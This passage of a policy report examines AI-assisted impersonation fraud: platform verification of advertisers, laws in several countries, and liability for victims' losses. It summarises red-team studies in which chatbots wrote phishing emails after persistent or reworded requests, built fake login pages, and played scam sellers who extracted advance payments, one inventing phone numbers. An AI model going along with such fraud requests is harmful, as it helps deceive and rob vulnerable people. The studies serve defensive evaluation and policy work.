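A platform can also ask an advertiser for identity documents, which is milder than a ban. If asking an honest advertiser does one twentieth as much harm as asking a fraudster prevents, the platform should ask any advertiser whose chance of being fraudulent exceeds 0.05/1.05, or about 5%.

Meta charged suspected fraudsters who fell below the threshold more by making them bid higher to win an ad auction. Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue afterwards, which suggests that the policy did some good. But a higher price mainly deters the fraudsters with the thinnest margins, and those running the most profitable scams can still afford it.

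Reuters also found that Meta limited how much revenue the team vetting suspicious advertisers could give up. In the first half of 2025, the limit was 0.15% of Meta's total revenue, or about $135 million. That was about 4% of the roughly $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk", such as those that falsely claimed to represent a brand or public figure. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

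### The cost of checking everyone

According to a later Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion and that blocking unverified ones could cost up to 4.8% of revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is up to $7.9 billion, so the lost sales could far exceed the cost of the checks.

A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser. At $20 each, Meta's $2 billion estimate would pay for 100 million checks, so it presumably includes other costs. Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process took too long, regardless of the price.

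The documents suggest that Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it, though they also state that the company could introduce the system in any country within six weeks. In November 2024, its staff considered announcing a voluntary worldwide plan, but the company postponed the announcement and then cancelled it.

Stone said that the documents "present a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but didn't provide a corrected figure. Meta says it removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising between January and early November 2025, and that user reports of scam advertisements fell 58% over 18 months. It calls verification "not a silver bullet" and says other tools are more effective.

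Meta's objection to the 10% estimate is reasonable, since the company made the projection for its own planning and may have counted broadly. But the fall in user reports is weak evidence of a similar fall in fraud, because people may stop reporting if a platform rejects most of their reports. The Graphika case supports the point that no single measure will stop the fraud. Still, an internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google, which by then had verified most of its advertisers.

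### Taiwan

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify people who advertise financial products. In 2024, Taiwan's regulators extended the duty to all advertisers after deciding that Meta had not done enough. According to Meta's staff, the regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. In 2025 it paid far less, about $590,000 for four violations.

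The reported effects of verification vary widely. Taiwan's digital ministry says that over about a year the rate of scam advertisements fell 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation scams. Meta's own tests in the places with compulsory verification found that scam advertisements fell immediately by up to 29%.

Both could be correct, because the ministry's figures cover a longer period, in which Taiwan also scanned Meta's advertisements with its own AI system and opened a portal for public reports. Meta's figure is probably the better estimate of verification's initial effect, while the ministry's figures show what verification may achieve alongside other measures and a large fine.

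Counts of visible advertisements can also mislead regulators. In Japan, Meta's staff identified the words people used to search its public advertisement library for scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. As Stone said, this removed real scams from the platform, but it would also have made the remaining problem look smaller than it was.

Some verified advertisers in Taiwan were dishonest even before the wider rule. One Meta analysis found that unverified advertisers there produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If this refers to totals, verified advertisers produced a third of it.

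Many of the advertisements that Meta blocked in Taiwan went to people elsewhere. Fraudsters usually target several countries at once, and when one was unavailable, Meta's system showed the advertisement more often in the others. A March 2025 document noted that the revenue and the harm would move to those countries. If four out of five blocked showings reappeared abroad, for example, blocking 100 in Taiwan would reduce the worldwide total by only 20. The estimates of 29% and 94% do not account for this displacement, so they overstate the worldwide benefit of verification in one country. Displacement also gives other governments a reason to introduce the same rule, as Meta's staff recognised.

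### Singapore

Singapore started with Facebook advertisements and accounts that impersonated key government office holders. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) gave Meta until 30 September 2025 to use enhanced facial recognition against them, and required it to prioritise reports from Singapore. Police had disrupted about 2,000 such advertisements and accounts in the year to June 2025.

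Facial recognition can help detect advertisers using someone else's identity, even when the platform doesn't know who paid for the ad, but it protects only people whose faces are on the list. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) reported in January that scams impersonating the listed officials had decreased, though it gave no figures, and that scammers had switched to impersonating other people. A second directive extended the protection to more officials, people at high risk of impersonation and notable Facebook users. Breaking either directive can bring a fine of up to S$1 million, plus S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction.

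The Singapore Police Force's broader *Code of Practice for Social Media Services* requires platforms to check all advertisers against government-issued records before publishing their advertisements. Platforms must also refuse advertisements for financial services unless the advertiser has a Singapore licence or a licensed firm's authorisation. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok have until 31 January 2027 to comply (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code*). The maximum fine is again S$1 million, but the government has proposed raising it to S$10 million.

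Chee reports that scam cases on online services fell 37% in 2025, the first full year under two earlier codes. The Singapore Police Force found that losses to scams impersonating government officials fell 31.7% in the first half of 2026, to S$90.8 million. Many of those scams begin with a phone call or message, so the directives on advertisements can explain at most part of the fall in losses.

Removal counts are even less informative. The Singapore Police Force (2026) reports that its information helped Meta act against nearly 3.8 million scam-linked accounts, pages and other items in 2026. That total may reflect better enforcement, more scams or both.

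### Britain, Australia and the European Union

The UK's Online Safety Act requires the largest platforms to tackle fraudulent advertising, but the detailed rules aren't final. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2026) closed on 2 October, and the regulator plans to publish its decisions by mid-2027. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* attributes part of the delay to a legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation.

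Under the draft code, a platform would check each financial advertiser against two lists kept by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The advertiser would have to appear on the register of authorised firms, have an authorised firm's approval or qualify for an exemption. The platform would bar anyone on the FCA's list of firms operating without permission. It would also have to test whether customers could use its own AI tools for making advertisements to commit fraud. Such testing might have caught the suggestions Horwitz received.

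Google already runs a version of the financial check. PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code* reports that its UK scheme began in 2021 and that similar checks covered 42 countries by June 2026. A register check stops an unlicensed investment firm from advertising, but a fraudster can copy a licensed firm's name and number from the public register, so the platform also has to confirm that the advertiser acts for that firm.

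The maximum penalty would be £18 million or 10% of global annual revenue, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom consults about draft code on fraudulent advertising* (2026). For Meta, 10% of 2024 revenue is about $16 billion, roughly what it projected it would earn that year from scams and banned goods. Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion, according to the internal documents, so a penalty near the British maximum would offset far more of that revenue than it expected.

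Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, is less specific about advertisers. Once the government designates an industry, companies in it must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. The government planned to start with banks, phone companies and certain digital platforms. Codes for each industry can add more detailed requirements, such as identity checks. For the most serious breaches, the maximum penalty is the greatest of about A$52.7 million, three times the benefit gained and 30% of turnover during the breach.

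Negotiators for the European Parliament and EU member states agreed on new payment services rules in November 2025. Financial advertisers would have to show very large platforms and search engines that they are authorised or exempt, or act for someone who is. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate banks that had refunded the victims. The rules have a long transition period and don't apply yet.

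| Place | Main duty on platforms | Maximum penalty or liability | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Check authority to speak for the brand, and FCA status (draft) | £18 million or 10% of global revenue | None yet |
| Taiwan | Verify all advertisers | $180,000 per unverified scam advertisement, according to Meta's staff | Scam advertisements down by up to 29% at once (Meta); impersonation down 94% over about a year (ministry) |
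| Singapore, directives | Detect misuse of protected people's faces | S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day | Fewer scams using listed officials, but a shift to other people |
| Singapore, new code | Check all advertisers against government records | S$1 million | None yet |
| Australia | Take reasonable steps against scams, once designated | At least A$52.7 million for the worst breaches | Too early to measure |
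| European Union | Check financial advertisers and remove known fraud | Compensation to banks | None yet |

### Who repays the victim

A bank usually has to refund a customer when a fraudster uses stolen details to take money from their account, but a victim who makes the payment themselves often bears the loss. US federal law, for example, generally doesn't require a bank to refund a transfer that the customer made, even if the customer was talking to a fake bank employee at the time.

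British victims are better protected because, since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent.

Under the agreed EU rules, if a fraudster poses as a customer's own bank, the bank must refund the full amount, provided that the customer informs it and reports the fraud to the police. A victim of a fake police officer or law firm wouldn't automatically get the same refund.

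Singapore's scheme makes banks, and in some cases phone companies, pay for certain phishing losses if they failed to meet specific duties. It excludes cases where victims made the payments themselves, which account for most scams there. In Australia, victims can seek compensation from a regulated company that broke its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund.

Banks pay for the British refunds, although they can't see the fraud until the customer tries to pay. Platforms could check the advertisers but contribute nothing to the refunds. Reuters reported that a UK regulator had linked Meta's products to 54% of payment scam losses in 2023.

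A simple formula shows how liability could change a platform's incentive to check:

saving to the platform per check = k × p × e × L

If 5% of new advertisers are fraudsters, each fraudster would cause $5,000 in losses, and a verification check stops 30% of them, then each check prevents $75 in losses on average. The platform saves nothing if it bears none of the victims' losses. If a check costs $20, the platform breaks even when it bears about 27% of the losses, or a larger share if it also counts the advertising revenue it gives up.

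One internal Meta analysis estimated that making the company liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is more than four times its estimate for verifying advertisers worldwide.

The EU's version would probably do less to encourage platforms to check advertisers, because a platform becomes liable only after it learns about the fraud. A platform that removes each advertisement promptly after a report would owe nothing for victims who clicked before then, so the rule encourages quick removal more than advance checks. The separate duty to check financial advertisers partly makes up for this.

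### Hijacked accounts and intermediaries

A fraudster who takes over a real company's advertising account inherits its verified status. Even the strongest identity check does not help, because the platform verified the real company before the takeover. Ofcom's draft code would require platforms to provide secure logins for advertising accounts and a way to report a takeover without being logged in. Platforms would also have to stop the account's advertisements until the owner regained control.

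The longer a hijacked account stays up, the more people it can defraud. Reuters describes a Canadian air force recruiter whose personal Facebook account was hijacked to promote a cryptocurrency scam. Meta took the account down more than a month later, after receiving more than 100 reports by the recruiter's estimate. By then at least five people had lost money, including a former colleague who lost C$40,000. This scam used ordinary posts, but an advertising account could reach far more people in the same time.

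Advertising agencies create a different problem, because the platform may know the agency but not its client. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, which share their accounts with smaller ones. Propellerfish, a consultancy hired by Meta, reported that fraudulent advertisers used AI to produce fake documents in case Meta asked for proof of identity. A photograph of a document can be faked, so Singapore's requirement to check government records is a better safeguard, though it may be hard to apply to foreign companies.

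The large agencies' accounts also had special protection. If software flagged their advertisements, the advertisements stayed up until a person reviewed them, which could take days. In May 2025 Meta's staff examined 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in a month. More than 75% of the spending came from protected accounts.

In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut the share of the company's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned advertising from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and relaxed other controls, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary. The rise suggests that checking advertisers' identities once, at the start, can't replace continued enforcement.

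Singapore's code counts agencies, influencers and anyone else who helps place an advertisement as advertisers, so the platform has to verify them too. Ofcom's draft is looser, because a platform that lacks enough control over an advertisement's placement to apply a measure itself need only make reasonable endeavours to have the measure implemented.

### Small advertisers

Verification costs small businesses proportionately more. If a platform passed on a $20 fee, a bakery spending $50 on a single advertisement would pay 40% extra, while a company spending $10,000 would pay 0.2% extra. Someone advertising an event that weekend may care more about the delay than the fee. A sole trader may also have no business registration to show, and a small agency may need written permission from each client.

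Exempting new or small customers would, however, leave a large gap in verification. A 2022 Meta analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Low-quality products aren't necessarily fraudulent, but the figure suggests that new accounts deserve more scrutiny than old ones. The other 30% were presumably ordinary businesses, which a blanket ban on new accounts would have wrongly rejected.

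Under Ofcom's draft, a platform could limit the spending or reach of accounts that pass the basic checks but still look risky, or review each of their advertisements before it runs. The platform would lift the limits once satisfied that the risk had gone, and the advertiser could appeal in the meantime. A spending cap of $50 a day would hardly affect a small bakery, but it would greatly reduce the number of people a fraudster could reach before the first complaints arrived.

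## Refusals and account bans by AI developers

An AI developer can step in when a fraudster asks a model to write the fake message or build the fake page, before an advertising platform has anything to check.

In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, describes three automatic safeguards. Filters screen the user's request. If it passes, it goes to the model, whose training inclines it to refuse harmful requests. More filters then check the reply before the user sees it. Developers also employ investigators, who look for signs of fraud across an account's conversations and ban the account if they find it.

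Developers train models on examples of harmful requests to teach them to refuse. This training makes a model tend to refuse but doesn't guarantee it, and the model's wording is also partly random. Reporters found that the same request could get opposite results in separate conversations. xAI's chatbot Grok refused to write an email that would cheat older people out of their savings. A few minutes later, it wrote one asking for their bank details and Social Security numbers.

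A high refusal rate is therefore less protective than it sounds. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

or 65%. With a refusal rate of 99%, it is still about 10%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model refuses some requests every time. But a series of refused requests also leaves a record, which can lead investigators to the account.

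### Why requests are hard to judge

A bank employee, someone running phishing drills for the bank's staff and a fraudster targeting its customers could all ask a model for the same short notice, in the bank's name, about unusual activity on customers' accounts. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, point out that malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form. Whether the notice is fraudulent depends on who sends it and where its link leads, and the model usually can't see either.

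Potential victims also show scam messages to AI models. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, and estimates that this is up to three times as common as using it for scams. OpenAI doesn't explain how it made the estimate, and it can count only the misuse it recognises, so the true ratio may be lower. Even so, a filter that blocked every conversation containing a fake bank message would stop many people from checking whether the message was fake.

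A longer conversation gives a model more context for judging a request. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each conversation consisted of 12 fixed requests that followed a fraud from planning to expansion. In one run, a model refused a request because the earlier ones suggested malicious intent, but in another it answered the same request with technical details and a warning about misuse.

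Overall, 88.5% of the replies were refusals or contained only generic information, and 5.6% contained material ready for use in a fraud. The researchers tried only simple ways of getting past the safeguards, so a skilled fraudster would probably have got more help.

Models helped more with posing as a chief executive than with the other two frauds in the study, romance scams and identity theft. They nearly always refused technical requests about identity theft when the user stated a criminal purpose. They were slightly less strict about the social side of fraud, where Mai and colleagues think the line between legitimate and harmful help is less clear. For example, a message from an executive about an urgent payment can be an ordinary business document.

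### The Reuters and Harvard test

In 2025 Reuters reporters tested six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. The chatbots mostly refused requests that openly described defrauding older people, but all six produced deceptive emails after the reporters persisted. Four of them (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI) also wrote emails in the name of the US tax agency demanding immediate payment, and text messages in the name of Bank of America or Chase. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters told it about the results.

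The reporters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, then chose the nine most convincing of several dozen emails. Heiding sent one to three of these to each of 108 older people in California who had volunteered for a study about emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link.

Heiding and Lermen describe the people who clicked as "successfully compromised", which is a strong term. The 11% is a share of people, most of whom received several emails. Of the 268 emails sent, 12 (4.5%) got a click. The security company Proofpoint told Reuters that 5.8% of the test emails its clients sent to their own staff succeeded, so the volunteers did slightly better than employees on the same measure. The groups are too different for the comparison to mean much, but it doesn't suggest that the AI emails were unusually persuasive.

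Nobody in the trial received emails written by people, so it can't show what difference AI made. Two of the emails offered free coffee and a discount scheme from made-up organisations, so the trial may be more informative about invented institutions than about fake banks.

Heiding and Lermen also tested six models from the same companies, sending each one ten requests in each of four categories. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied with at least seven of the ten requests in at least one category. A low compliance rate doesn't stop a fraudster who needs only one good email, and one of the emails that volunteers clicked on came from Claude.

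### Refusing part of the job

Refusal rates also miss cases where a model answers but leaves out what the fraudster needs. In Ji and colleagues' experiment on fake login pages, the models produced some output for 96.8% of requests. The researchers had reworded many requests to get past safeguards and sent nearly a third of all requests to uncensored models. Without the uncensored models, the figure was still 95.3%.

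OpenAI's GPT-5 refused most often, receiving 7% of the requests but accounting for 40% of the cases with no output. It was also more cautious about a bank than a shop. The table compares GPT-5 with the older GPT-4.1, using 518 requests to each model for each brand.

| Brand to imitate | GPT-5: produced output | GPT-5: page showed the brand's name | GPT-4.1: produced output | GPT-4.1: page showed the brand's name |
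| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 87.6% | 20.1% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Amazon | 83.6% | 6.6% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| PayPal | 77.6% | 2.1% | 92.9% | 73.4% |
| Wells Fargo | 75.9% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 90.2% |

GPT-5 refused only about a quarter of the 518 requests to copy Wells Fargo's login page, but just 12 requests produced a page with the bank's name on it. Whether or not safety training caused this, a login page without the bank's name is of little use for impersonating the bank.

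Ji and colleagues warn that uneven refusals could push attackers towards brands that models protect less. The difference in refusals between Amazon and Wells Fargo is probably too small to have this effect, since a fraudster can ask again. The difference in branding might matter more.

### Tests of newer models

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a study for the security company F-Secure, tested ten newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model played a seller who offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance, a common scam on marketplace sites. The test shows whether a model will handle the whole conversation with a victim, although this scam doesn't involve impersonating an institution. Each model also played the buyer, so no real people took part.

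The table shows six of the ten models. Each had 120 conversations, and the remaining conversations ended in other ways, such as the buyer leaving.

| Model playing the seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 |
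| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 13 | 99 | 4 |

The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%) across all ten models. Grok refused every time, although an earlier version had been among the more compliant models in Heiding and Lermen's test a year before. The two tests used different tasks, but the contrast suggests that results for one version of a model do not reliably predict results for the next.

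Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer only seven times, almost as rarely as GPT-6.1. But it usually let the buyer pay on delivery, and the buyer paid in advance far less often. Squire therefore argues that tests should record what happens to the other party's money as well as refusals. This works better for conversations because a model can protect someone without ending the chat.

Recognising the scam helped but did not always prevent payment. In 472 conversations, the model acting as the seller treated the exchange as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, but the buyer still paid in 133 of them. In some cases, the model reasoned that it intended to deliver the furniture, which a language model can't do.

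The most suspicious version of the buyer wanted evidence of a real person who could be found again. Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. A fraudster posing as a bank employee could use the same tactic. In both cases, the target's defence is to find the number independently.

The 61% isn't a forecast for human victims, because Squire had instructed the AI buyers to want the furniture and told them they were in a simulation. The seller's instructions described an outwardly ordinary sale and never mentioned a scam. Some honest sellers ask for a delivery fee in advance, so part of the models' compliance may reflect a reasonable reading of the instructions rather than willingness to defraud.

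### Open models that recognise phishing

People can download open models and run them on their own computers, without the developer's filters or investigators. The model's training is then the only built-in safeguard. *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Doddipatla, 2026) tested whether this training makes a model refuse when it can tell that a request is for phishing.

Five open models first classified requests as phishing or not, and their answers matched the final labels 87% to 97% of the time. Eight models, including these five, then received 800 phishing requests for web pages, emails, texts and phone scripts. The paper contrasts recognition rates of up to 96% with compliance rates of up to 98.5% for phone scripts, but the 98.5% comes from Vicuna, an older model that wasn't among the five tested for recognition.

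Models that recognise phishing requests equally well can differ widely in how often they comply with them. When used to judge requests, Microsoft's Phi-3 missed fewer than 1% of those for phishing, but it produced usable material for 82% to 91.5% of them, depending on the type. Llama 3.1 recognised phishing just as well but complied much less often, with 2.5% of requests for phishing web pages and 33.5% of those for text messages.

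The recognition rates are probably too high, because most of the final labels came from a majority vote of the same five models being tested. Mishra and colleagues had also told the models to label doubtful requests as phishing. This helped them catch nearly all the bad requests, but Phi-3 wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless ones and Llama 3.1 flagged 26%. The harmless requests included questions about how to spot a lookalike Amazon address.

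A model that can identify phishing when asked may still write it, because classifying a request and answering it are different tasks. Mishra and colleagues therefore trained separate classifiers, small models that check each request before the main model receives it. These could help a company that runs an open model for its staff, but a fraudster running one at home has no reason to install them.

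### What 98% accuracy means

The best classifier was 98.27% accurate on a test set in which about half the requests were for phishing. In ordinary use, the share would be far lower. Let m be the share of requests that are malicious and a the classifier's accuracy, and assume that it is equally accurate on malicious and harmless requests. Then

share of blocks that are correct = (m × a) / [m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − a)]

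If one request in 1,000 is malicious, 5.4% of the classifier's blocks would be correct. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 98 of the 100 malicious ones and about 1,730 harmless ones. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 1,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one request in 1,000 is malicious. If one in ten were malicious, 86% of the blocks would be correct. The classifier is therefore much more useful on accounts that already look suspicious, and a developer could use its alerts to choose accounts for closer inspection instead of blocking every flagged request.

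A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second classifier with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the share of blocks that are correct from 5% to about 76%. But two classifiers that read the same text will tend to make the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Evidence from outside the text, such as a stolen payment card or a link to a banned account, is more likely to be independent.

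A developer also loses business when it wrongly refuses customers. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. Willner said that companies seek a balance between too much enforcement and too little to keep their products competitive. Each company therefore has some reason to be less strict than it would be if its rivals had to follow the same rules.

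### What bans achieve

Investigators can find frauds that look harmless in any single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Human workers handled tasks Claude couldn't, such as live video calls.

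The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a single chat revealed the deception or how the studio made its money. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled, so refusals did almost nothing to stop the scheme. Investigators could see the whole operation by comparing accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to other AI developers, whose models the studio had used for images and suggested replies.

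The same publication describes a person or group in Iran who built malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the work was split into smaller tasks. Here too, the pattern across the account was more revealing than the individual requests.

A ban often causes only a short interruption. OpenAI reports that scammers very often try to start again after a ban, with some changes to avoid detection. Anthropic banned a reseller that supplied biology researchers in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, and the reseller regained access within days. That case didn't involve fraud, but a large scam operation might be able to buy access from a similar reseller.

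Banning a user also doesn't disable what they have already built. Anthropic banned a user who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system ran on local models and continued to operate. A fake login page would likewise keep collecting passwords after its maker was banned, and the websites of fake law firms like those in "False Witness" would stay online until a hosting company removed them.

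Victims may not learn of a ban, or may hear a false explanation for it. After WhatsApp banned a scam network's investment groups, the scammers wrote messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. Developers rarely know who the victims are, so they depend on messaging platforms and banks to warn victims.

Nobody has published a good estimate of the amount of fraud that account bans prevent. Counts of banned accounts don't measure it, because one group may control thousands of accounts and replace them cheaply. A better measure would be how long each group stays inactive after a ban, and how many people it contacts before and after. This would require messaging platforms and AI developers to combine their records.

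### Do refusals only move fraudsters to open models?

Critics can argue that refusals only push fraudsters towards open models. There is some direct evidence of such movement. The reseller that Anthropic banned changed its service so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. OpenAI also noted in its February 2026 publication on malicious uses that groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A fraudster could therefore keep using a strict model for translation and find another for forged documents.

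The experiment with login pages is the best evidence that fraudsters get worse results when they move to uncensored models. These models answered nearly every request, but their copies looked worse and worked less often. Fraudsters can repeat a request until they get a working page. This took an average of 4.4 requests with the uncensored models and 1.2 with GPT-4.1, a minor difference when each request costs so little. Repeating the request does less to improve how the page looks.

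For a fraudster turned away by a stricter model, the uncensored models should be compared with that model rather than with GPT-4.1. GPT-5, which refused most often, produced a working page for only 27.3% of requests, against 22.5% for the uncensored models, so a fraudster who switched from GPT-5 to an uncensored model would have had only a slightly lower success rate. A fraudster could also have used Llama 4, which succeeded 77.8% of the time. Ji and colleagues grouped it with the commercial models, but anyone can download it.

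For written messages, however, Mai and colleagues found that 22.5% of replies from two uncensored models contained ready-to-use material, about four times the average for all the models in their study. The two results are compatible, because even a small model can write the few good sentences that a convincing email needs.

Open models have also become more capable. In Squire's test, the open models Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM were among the models that most often agreed to act as the seller, even though nobody had modified them to remove their refusals. When they agreed, the buyer paid in at least 85% of conversations. Testing these models on login pages would show whether the quality gap has closed, but the published results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

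Still, many fraudsters had not switched to other tools by 2025. Duncan Okindo, who spent about four months captive in a scam compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border, told Reuters that ChatGPT was "the most-used AI tool to help scammers". Every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI had also reported using it daily. Workers mostly needed translations and polite replies, and there is little reason for a model to refuse such requests.

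Refusals therefore seem to hinder fraudsters most when the task needs a strong model, and least when it needs only a short text. When fraudsters switch to running models on their own computers, the developer also loses the records its investigators rely on. This is an argument for concentrating refusals on clearly harmful requests, such as a request for a forged police notice, and monitoring accounts to catch other misuse.

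### Liability for AI suppliers

Most laws against AI fraud apply to the person who commits it. According to Reuters, Texas made it a crime to run financial scams with AI-generated media or phishing messages, but the law doesn't make AI companies liable for supplying the tools.

Mai and colleagues point to offences under the UK's Fraud Act 2006 of possessing, making or supplying articles for use in fraud. To commit the supply offence, the supplier must know that the article is designed or adapted for fraud, or intend someone to use it for fraud. That requirement fits the seller of a phishing kit much better than the developer of a general chatbot.

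In February 2024, the FTC proposed broadening its impersonation rule by adding a revised version of the "means and instrumentalities" clause it had earlier left out. The clause would have covered companies that knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation, and the FTC gave AI platforms as an example. The proposal seems to have stalled. In September 2026, the FTC was still asking for comment on whether to update the rule.

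If a developer were liable only for what it actually knew, it could reduce its risk by investigating less. A "reason to know" standard would also cover a developer that ignored obvious signs, such as repeated reports about the same account. But every large developer knows that some of its users are fraudsters, so a court would have to decide how specific a warning must be to count as reason to know.

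Heiding and Lermen suggest legally requiring AI companies to monitor and disrupt misuse, with possible civil liability for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. The main argument for this is that victims and banks currently bear most of the cost when a model helps a fraudster, although the developer can see requests that they can't.

Such a claim would be difficult to prove. A victim would need to know which model the fraudster used, and usually only the developer or the police could establish that. The victim might also have to show that the fraud would have failed without the model. That is hard if the model translated a message, and easier if it conducted the whole conversation in a long scam.

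Liability could also lead to too many refusals. A developer that must pay for frauds it misses, but not for legitimate requests it refuses, has a reason to block anything doubtful, including genuine bank notices and staff phishing drills. A law could limit this by protecting developers from liability if they meet a set standard, such as promptly investigating reports and closing linked accounts.

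Open models are the hardest case, because their developers can't monitor or ban people who run them privately. If the law exempted these developers, fraudsters would have more reason to use their models. If it held them responsible for every later use, few companies would risk releasing a capable model, and honest users would lose access too. The law could instead require developers only to test how useful a model is for fraud before releasing it, since they can't recall it afterwards.

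## What impersonation does to trust in genuine institutions

No countermeasure stops every fake, so people still have to decide which messages and calls to believe. They lose money to fraudsters if they believe too many, and may miss a real fraud alert, a tax refund or a call from the police if they believe too few. These false rejections are another harm caused by impersonation, but crime statistics don't count them.

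### Why expensive cues worked

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how a sign that anyone is allowed to acquire can still be informative. In his main example, employers can't see which applicants are worth 1 to them and which are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2, and makes nobody more productive. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

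Reaching y* therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. Less productive workers gain from this only if y* is below 1. More productive workers gain if y*/2 is below 1, so they gain only if y* is below 2. If employers ask for an amount between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and employers can rely on it as a sign of productivity.

A letterhead, a call centre or a polished website can separate real institutions from fake ones in a similar way, as long as

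cost of faking the cue > what the fraud would earn

Suppose a convincing call centre would cost a fraudster $50,000, and the fraud would take $30,000 before someone shut it down. Fraudsters would have no reason to set one up, so customers could treat the call centre as good evidence of a real bank. If AI voices cut the cost to $500, the same fraud would make a $29,500 profit, and the call centre would no longer be good evidence.

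The analogy with Spence is loose, because education costs his productive workers less than it costs others, whereas a bank pays about as much for headed paper as a fraudster does. The bank can afford its call centre because it spreads the cost over many customers and many years, while a fraudster expects to close soon. Cues therefore protected people best against small, short-lived frauds, and were never much of a barrier to one like that at Fideuram, where €95 million would have paid for almost any props. Phishing kits had already made bank websites cheap to copy before generative AI, so AI has mainly reduced the cost of faking conversations, voices and paperwork.

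### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how a market can collapse when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. In a version of his used-car example, owners know what their cars are worth and buyers know only the average. At a price P, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than P to them. If values are spread evenly from zero upwards, those cars are worth P/2 on average. If buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does, the average car on offer is worth 0.75P to them, so they won't pay P. This is true at every price, so no cars are sold, although every sale could have left both sides better off.

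Akerlof concluded more broadly that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money cheated buyers lose.

Texting by banks could break down in much the same way. Suppose 95 of every 100 texts in banks' names are genuine, but customers ignore them all to be safe. The banks then get little from texting, so they move nine-tenths of their messages to their apps. That leaves 9.5 genuine texts for every 5 fakes. The genuine share falls to about 66%, and the banks still texting have even less reason to continue.

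The comparison with used cars fails in two ways. A car dealer can lower the price to make up for a buyer's doubts, but a fraud warning has no price for a bank to lower. A bank can also make its customers safer by leaving a channel completely. Once customers know that the bank never texts, they can reject every text in its name without missing a real one, whereas car buyers gain nothing when the last good car leaves the market.

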